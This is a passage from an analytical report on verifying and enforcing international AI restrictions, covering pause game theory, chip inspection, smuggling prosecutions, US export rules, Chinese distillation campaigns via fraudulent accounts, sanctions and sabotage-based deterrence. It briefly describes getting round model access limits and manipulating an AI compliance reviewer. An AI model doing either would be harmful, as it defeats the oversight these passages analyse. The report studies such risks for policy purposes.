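| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
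| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

Month 31.8 is the end of the period the game covers, not a collapse. After that, less of the planned 36-month pause remains than a country that cheated would need to catch up. Matching safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and raises the amount both countries will pay for monitoring.

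Near-equal rivals have less time to respond because a follower with plenty of chips doesn't depend on diffusion, which weakens as the gap closes. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two are level, a country that advances in secret is ahead at once, so the time available depends on how large a lead would leave the other unable to respond.

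If the gap between the United States and China is narrow, an agreement between them needs better monitoring from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the two countries pause for five years from 2035, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example.

### From a pause to limits on access

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them, and small changes to them have large effects. If the payoff from a successful breakout were 4 instead of 3.2, ξ would rise to 0.69 and the necessary window to 12.5 months, so cooperation would be impossible from the first day. The model also assumes that findings are always true and that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes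 the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first once the planned pause ends. The breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to coerce its rival.

Gan models a pause in development, whereas most of the restrictions of 2026 limit who may use a finished model. The detection formula also applies to these if w is the time before a violation becomes irreversible. If a company needs 30 days of queries to distil a restricted model, and the developer's monitoring takes 20 days on average to notice, the chance of stopping the company in time is 1 − e^(−30/20), or 78%. If the company uses enough accounts to finish in 10 days and monitoring still takes 20 days on average, the chance falls to 39%.

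A distiller is harder to deter than a country in a pause, because a company that loses its accounts may be roughly where it would have been if it had never tried, so R is close to C. As the difference between them approaches zero, ξ grows without limit, and only near-certain detection deters. Developers therefore need some further penalty for distillers, such as a lawsuit or a trade restriction. Published weights cannot be recalled, so either monitoring has to expose the plan before release, or the developer planning the release has to fear being punished afterward.

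### What inspectors could check now

Gan's game assumes a supply of findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, examines where findings could come from. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared activities comply with the rules and that it has no large undeclared ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

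The easiest way to start detecting violations is to track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could visit declared data centres today, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places. But a country that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place, so this method would need chips that are harder to tamper with.

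Undeclared data centres are a much harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could link far more chips, 15.7 million, to a company that owned them. Epoch looked for sites it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but even they would struggle with small sites. A large data centre can be recognised by its cooling equipment, but a small one looks like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings to check. Even the large ones have not been counted precisely. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts.

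For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones before anybody hides them. Inspectors would then need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins, to find the chips that countries already have.

Inspectors could check that a known data centre isn't doing a forbidden training run by accounting for its chips' time. The operator would list what the chips did, and the inspectors would repeat a sample of the work to confirm the list, then work out whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. If the operator of a centre with 10,000 chips can account for 95% of their time in a month, the unexplained 5% equals 500 chips running all month. That may be harmless at one site, but a country could combine the unexplained time from many sites.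 Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both countries trust with their secrets, which would be difficult to build.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a short digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. They could then check a site's past activity without reading its traffic as it passes, but the method would not help with sites they don't know about.

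A cruder approach would limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but not for splitting a large training run across groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but no access to code.

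Testing what a finished model can do raises different difficulties. Inspectors must know that they are testing the model the developer deploys, and secure areas on some existing chips could help show this. But the tests are still immature, so even a test of the right model may not reveal what a government wants to know.

### Research leaves fewer traces

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violation needs, so a long pause might have to restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a rule. It cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

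An idea that works in a small experiment often fails at a larger scale, and testing it at that scale takes far more chips. A secret group might therefore want to use a large data centre that inspectors already monitor, and the inspectors could look there for undeclared training methods. Such inspections would not stop the secret research, but they would make its results harder to use.

People may be a better source of information than machines. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage them to report violations. The US financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

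Baker and colleagues also find that whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are the methods closest to ready. They describe three technical methods: features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Without substantial engineering progress, a determined state could probably get around all three. With all six methods in place, a state that defeated one would still face the others.

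By Gan's figures, three independent methods that each have a 12% chance of exposing a secret project within a year have a combined chance of 32%, which is just enough for deterrence at the start of the main example. Two years later, when the window is 5.74 months, their combined chance is only 17%. The methods may also not be independent, because a state that frightens its researchers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

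AI could also take over much of the research. An AI system can be copied, and a project that relies on it needs fewer people who might reveal the violation. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a violator that can use AI to do its research needs only chips.

### The danger of being inspected

In Gan's game, monitoring uses resources but reveals only violations. Real inspectors see more, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this extra information is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own arms.

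Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting a violation, but inspections that give a detection chance above 40% expose so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if each would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of their cases. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States had little reason to trust weaker inspections, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years and outsiders learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies therefore took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons skilfully, and the United States invaded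 in 2003. Gan assumes that findings are always true, which leaves out cases where a state is complying but cannot prove it.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most American and Soviet agreements during the Cold War also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other causes may also have contributed to the failures of arms control in those settings.

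Coe and Vaynman also reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Gan. If inspections revealed violations and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, even if the inspecting state could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, that state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as fast as it would have without an agreement, so the agreement would leave it no worse off. Part of the disagreement comes from the cost of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible. If η is zero in Gan's formula, countries can monitor as much as they like, and any window longer than zero is enough. But a country that has paused its own programme may lose ground while restarting that it would have kept by racing, so the speed of the response still matters for a pause in AI development.

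### How much an AI inspection would reveal

The trade-off is most severe when the restricted activity is small, quick, easy to mistake for civilian work and close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which takes place slowly in a few large plants, with turning it into a weapon, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. For AI, counting chips in a large commercial data centre resembles inspecting a plant, while checking whether a laboratory has discovered a better algorithm is more like searching the bases.

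In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI as a whole in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and occur throughout the economy. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but verifying what an AI model is for would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

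This argument is strongest against rules on what a model may do or which armed forces may use it. It is weaker against limits on the number of chips or the size of a training run, because inspectors can check much of this without examining the model. Compliance with a rule on access to hacking or biological capabilities is harder to check. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the information about viruses they can provide, and inspectors have to test a model to find out.

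### Inspecting without exposing secrets

The methods ready today depend heavily on access to buildings and people, so they expose the most information. Newer methods could expose less. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices vetted by both countries collect data from the chips and pass it to a small, jointly guarded cluster for confidential analysis. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. If either method worked perfectly, inspectors would learn only about violations.

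A device that reads the data passing between chips would be an excellent tool for spying if anyone tampered with it, so an inspected state would have to trust every company that supplied a part. An AI reviewer might miss a violation if a laboratory disguised its code or manipulated the reviewer, and the laboratory would also have to prove that it had submitted all its code. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. This limit protects ordinary users and researchers, but it also leaves small secret clusters unmonitored.

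Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree, for instance, that AI in weapons must use distinct hardware or carry a technical marker that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The cartel could make some weapons easier to count, but a state could hide a military system by leaving the marker off. The cartel would also do little to keep hacking or biological capabilities from outsiders, since a criminal can do harm with a civilian model.

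Political change may alter what rivals will accept even if the technology stays the same. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic changes such as a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that relied on informal understandings then tend to choose agreements with light monitoring, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If AI follows this pattern, an opportunity for an agreement could come at short notice and pass quickly. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of development, so negotiators would have only the methods already built and tested.

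## Enforcement against evasion, from prosecution to sabotage

A violation that monitoring exposes costs the violator nothing unless someone punishes it. Suppose evading a restriction brings an expected gain of G, and the authorities impose a penalty worth F with probability p. Evasion does not pay if

pF > G.

A smuggler who expects to make $10 million and sees a 5% chance of punishment will hold back only if the penalty would cost him more than $200 million. If the chance is 20%, $50 million is enough.

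Raising the probability and raising the penalty have the same effect in this formula, but a court can take only the assets within its reach. If an offender's reachable assets are worth A and the court can take all of them, the probability p has to exceed G/A.

| Evader | Assets within reach | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed company | $10 billion | 0.1% |
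| Small trading firm | $50 million | 20% |
| Shell company | $1 million | No chance is high enough |

Prison can replace a fine, but only for people the police can arrest. An anonymous customer, or a company in a country that won't extradite its staff, is as hard to punish as the shell company, even if it is rich. A foreign state has a great deal to lose, but it can retaliate, so the punisher has to decide whether punishing it is worth the retaliation it may provoke.

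### Smuggled chips and the people charged

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips reached China in 2024 despite the restrictions, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. This implies that legal purchases and domestic production supplied roughly 1.2 million,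 so smuggled chips could make up anything from a fifth to more than half of the total.

The cases vary widely in size. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four men over about 400 older A100 chips, according to CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S*. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges $2.5 billion in orders and at least $510 million in servers diverted to China, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In October it arrested the owner of a California computer company over servers worth $300 million. Taiwan had indicted nine people the month before, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

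Most of this is still only alleged. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder pleaded not guilty, and a sales manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its rules, and it has cut ties with all three. Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support and calls smuggling "a losing proposition", a phrase it repeated in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

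By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to a government statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The statement also claims an 18-fold rise in fines compared with the Biden years, but that figure covers every kind of export violation, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement. Defendants in the chip cases face up to 20 years in prison, though sentences can be far shorter. In June a Californian court sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

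A crude calculation suggests that the charges cover a small part of the trade. In one purchase in the Californian case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip with the usual eight chips to a server. At that price, the chips in Epoch's median estimate would be worth some $23 billion. The Super Micro and Californian cases together allege diversions of about $810 million, or 3.5% of that. The true share is probably higher, because there are other cases and newer chips give more computing power per dollar. A smuggler's risk also builds up over repeated shipments, so someone with a 3.5% chance of being caught on each one has a 35% chance of being caught over twelve.

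Enforcement that fails to deter a middleman can still raise the buyer's price, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a middleman moving $300 million of servers thinks he has a 10% chance of receiving a punishment he would pay $100 million to avoid. He will charge about $10 million extra for the risk, which adds 3% to the buyer's cost. If the cost of a capability falls by two-thirds each year, that increase delays the buyer by about 11 days. Doubling the buyer's cost would require an expected punishment equivalent to $300 million, the full value of the servers.

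A penalty can also come too late. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Agents visited its site in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Justice Department had announced no charges by late November 2026, when the government put the company on a trade blacklist, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If any of its chips did go to China in 2024, their users had two years to use them before the blacklisting.

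It is unclear when Megaspeed's supply stopped. Nvidia says it cut the company off in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, and Nvidia's reply that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed the Commerce Department for moving slowly against companies like Megaspeed. Such disputes may reasonably lead a smuggler to lower his estimate of p.

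### What the United States now sells to China

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. On the same day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

The formal rule followed in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, a chipmaker may sell China no more than half of what it ships to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff. Nvidia's better Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

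Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies had requested, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The US rules rate an H200 as equal to an H100 in computing power. So the government approved more computing power for China in six months than smugglers had delivered through 2025, based on Epoch's median estimate. An assessment of how well the chip restriction holds therefore has to count licences as well as smuggling.

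US approval does not guarantee that chips reach China, however. Beijing restricts H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason but formed a board committee on national security the same day, amid growing scrutiny in Washington. If scrutiny was the reason, Nvidia gave up legal sales without being fined, as the formula predicts for a company with so much within reach. Bessent said he expected no change in the government's policy.

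Licences don't keep chips from everyone on Washington's blacklist. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October. Legal sales reduce the reward for smuggling H200s, but not for smuggling Blackwell chips.

Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, compared with 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

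A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close the remote-access loophole. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule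 Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule penalises those the United States has leverage over, such as a Malaysian data centre that will need more American chips next year, rather than Chinese developers, who have little to fear from American courts. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China. It was still pending in Congress in late November, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

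### Distillation without a penalty

A company can distil an American model without moving goods across a border, so it needs no middleman whom the police could arrest. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had got round its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name anyone responsible. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describe these disclosures.

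They are accusations by competitors, not court findings, and they rest on company records that outsiders cannot inspect. They also concern what the three companies took, not how much it helped them. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch thinks DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and says that even a third of the total is larger "by orders of magnitude". A third is only 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek's share was probably well below a third, since MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges.

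CNAS acknowledges that the benefit of distillation is hard to measure. Measuring it would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the necessary ingredients. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers distilled those skills from American models or because they concentrated on what customers pay for. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep up distillation campaigns unless they were worthwhile. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

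The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4. It found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and it previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish offenders. In June, CNAS still described the act as a proposal, and it could not penalise anyone until it became law.

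Just Security argues that distillers expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. When a developer closes their accounts, other accounts replace them within hours. F in the formula is therefore close to zero, and so is pF, however good the developer's detection is.

Detection also depends partly on the cloud companies that sell access to a developer's model. They have less to lose than the developer if a rival copies it, and they earn money from the traffic, promise their customers privacy and often host the accused companies' models as well. According to CNAS, a campaign spread over several providers leaves each with only a fragment of the evidence, and legal limits on sharing data make it difficult to combine the fragments.

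### Estimating what nobody caught

If N violations take place and the authorities find a share p of them, the record contains only the product, pN. Three exposed campaigns could therefore be three out of four or three out of forty. Prosecutions may rise because the police are working harder or because there are more smugglers to catch. Without an estimate of p, nobody can tell whether the expected penalty, pF, exceeds the gain from evasion, G.

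A second, independently compiled list of cases would help estimate how many smuggling networks exist. Suppose prosecutors know of 20 networks, journalists know of 30, and 6 are on both lists. The journalists have then found 30% of the prosecutors' networks. If they have found the same share of all networks, their 30 cases imply a total of about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. But the two lists aren't independent, because journalists read indictments and prosecutors read newspapers. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

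Trade records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much was smuggled.

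Another way to look for smuggling is to compare the computing power that China seems to use with the amount it is known to have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the work that Chinese companies do and 2.7 million from a count of supplies. The two figures are close, but the supply count already includes reports of smuggling, and the author admits that the demand estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. A 10% error in either figure would be about as large as all the smuggling documented so far.

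A study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This evidence does not depend on arrests or informants, but it does not show how the developers got access to the chips, and they may have rented some abroad.

Random inspection would give the most trustworthy figure. Inspectors usually follow tips, so their success rate doesn't show how often chips go missing among ordinary buyers. If they instead inspected 200 randomly chosen buyers and found chips missing at 10, the rate among all buyers would probably be between about 2% and 9%. A developer can similarly test its monitoring for distillation by running mock campaigns. If it catches 30 out of 40, then finding three real campaigns suggests that there were about four. This estimate relies on the generous assumption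 that real distillers are no more skilful than the testers.

### Sanctions and their price

Sanctions can reach companies that courts cannot. Just Security proposes sanctioning the accused distillers in three stages. First, the Commerce Department would put them on its Entity List, the trade blacklist, and deny them American goods and technology. Then the president would bar American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of individuals who took part. If the campaigns continued, the government would finally cut off the companies themselves and threaten foreign firms that dealt with them.

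Each stage would come with conditions for lifting the penalty, such as a verifiable promise to stop, because a company that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to change its behaviour. Acting in stages also leaves the government with harsher penalties to threaten if the first ones fail.

This would do much harm to a developer that wants foreign customers, investors and chips, but little to one that serves the Chinese market with Chinese chips. Chinese firms have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being blacklisted. A US rule automatically extended restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, but the US suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

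Just Security expects China to retaliate against sanctions by using its control of critical minerals, since the United States has no meaningful domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Suppose sanctions would prevent 4 units of harm to the United States, and retaliation would cause 6. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the expected harm is 3 units and the sanctions are worthwhile, but at 80% it rises to 4.8 and they are not. China can therefore protect its companies just by making retaliation look likely.

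Events in November 2026 fit this picture of mutual caution. China's Commerce Ministry said the new chip rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. Days later it extended a pause in its restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A researcher at the ministry told reporters that China was being patient but had "many options", according to the Hindustan Times.

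### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sanctions are slow, and a state that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals may not be deterred by them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a harsher deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which no state launches a nuclear attack because the victim would launch one in return.

A state that seeks dominance through AI may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and gain the power to decide whether its rivals survive. Rivals lose in both cases, so they would rather wreck the project than let it finish. The state can foresee this, so it does not try. Rivals threaten to escalate from spying on the project to covertly spoiling its training runs, and finally to physically damaging its data centres. Unlike a country that responds to a violation by restarting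 the race, a saboteur does not have to build anything dangerous itself.

Sabotage can prevent a breakout without deterring one. Let a project cost K and be worth V to the state if it succeeds. The rival notices it in time with probability d, and sabotage then stops it with probability s. Trying is a bad bet only if

ds > 1 − K/V.

If success is worth five times the cost, ds has to exceed 80%, which requires about a 90% chance at each step. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, ds has to exceed 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might let one state reshape the world on its own terms, so the ratio could well be that high. A determined state would then keep trying, and its rivals would have to stop it each time.

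Wider damage makes a better deterrent. If V is 100, K is 1, and the attack also destroys commercial data centres worth 50, the state holds back when ds exceeds 66%. But destroying another country's computing industry is also much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues count surveilling rival projects, choosing thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. To maintain the arrangement, they propose transparency into data centres, escalation ladders that states make clear to one another in advance, and data centres far from cities.

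They propose transparency because a rival's project is hard to see. It works best for huge training runs, which are hard to hide. It is much less useful against the small sites and algorithmic discoveries that worry Scher, and d will fall as efficiency improves. States may also refuse it. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that a state resists inspections when they help a rival attack it, and these inspections would serve partly to show the rival where to strike. MAIM needs every great power to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed to attack, but each has an interest in hiding and fortifying them.

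Thresholds are hard to set because a bid for dominance uses the same chips and much the same training as a commercial model, so a rival has to act on suspicion. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if a bid succeeded, sabotage works 60% of the time, and sabotage has a 30% chance of starting a conflict in which the rival loses 60. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival is more than 30% sure that the bid is real. If the operation is covert and the chance of conflict is only 3%, that threshold falls to 3%. A rival that followed this logic would attack many projects that were not bids for dominance.

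An announced ladder should reduce such mistakes, because each state would know what provokes the others. But each would also know how far it can safely go. If the announced limit is a certain size of training run, a state can stay just below it and improve its algorithms instead, so the limit soon does less to restrict capabilities. A vague limit avoids this but leaves more room for misunderstanding. If Barnett is right that AI development has no clear points of no return, any limit will probably be somewhat arbitrary.

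Keeping data centres away from cities would make an attack less deadly and so less likely to provoke a war. Starting with covert operations is also meant to reduce the risk of war, but the risk grows with each operation. If each has a 3% chance of leading to open conflict, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 46%. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that the act it forbids, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable, whereas MAIM requires states to strike first, based on a forecast of what a rival's computers will be able to do.

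History gives some reason to doubt that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues show that leaders contemplate such attacks by citing the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, and a saboteur who can try repeatedly has good odds. If each attempt has an even chance of stopping the project, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of stopping it. But the attempts may not be independent, because engineers who find one intrusion will look for others. A spoiled training run can restart from a saved copy, so many attacks would delay the project by weeks or months rather than end it. Covert sabotage may also pass for an ordinary fault, in which case it would delay the project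 without deterring anyone.

The threat of sabotage is a mutual deterrent only if the state that is behind can stop the leader. That deterrent may weaken as the leader nears dominance, when it matters most. The leader probably has the best AI for finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, while its rivals have to break in with worse AI. They could still bomb the leader's data centres, but at a much greater risk of war.

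Even a fully credible threat of sabotage works only against projects that have something to sabotage. Once a developer has published a model's weights, destroying its data centre removes none of the copies. Terrorists and criminals who run such a model have no large training run to sabotage, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on access controls against them instead.

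## Giving excluded parties a reason to comply

A restriction can also last because the parties it excludes get something for complying. With penalties alone, evasion does not pay if the expected penalty, pF, exceeds the gain, G. If the enforcers also provide a benefit worth B, and withdraw it from anyone they catch, a state does better by complying if

p(F + B) > G.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a violation (G), the penalty is 5 (F) and the chance of being caught is 50% (p). The penalty alone gives an expected loss of 2.5, which is far too little to deter the state. If the state would also lose a benefit worth 20 when caught, the expected loss rises to 12.5, which exceeds the gain. The benefit does not deter violations if the state would keep it afterward. Withdrawing a benefit is also less likely than sabotage to start a war.

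### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build bombs. In the model, a leader and a laggard decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may cause an accident that harms both countries, but it may also produce a discovery that is useful immediately. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the country that makes it and hurts the other. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

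Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends for good and the countries go back to competing. Both countries can gain. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and accidents are rarer because only one country is experimenting.

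A single exchange would probably fail, because whoever delivered first would have no way to make the other deliver. Repeated exchanges let each side punish the other by stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared technology is worth 4 a year to the laggard. If the laggard breaks the bargain, it gets 10 in the first year and then only 1 a year from racing. Over a single year, breaking the bargain is therefore better. If there is always a 90% chance that the relationship will last another year, complying is worth 40 and breaking the bargain 19. If the chance is only 50%, complying is worth 8 and breaking the bargain 11. The laggard complies if the chance is at least two-thirds. A laggard that expects the breakthrough soon, or expects the leader to change its policy, therefore has little reason to comply.

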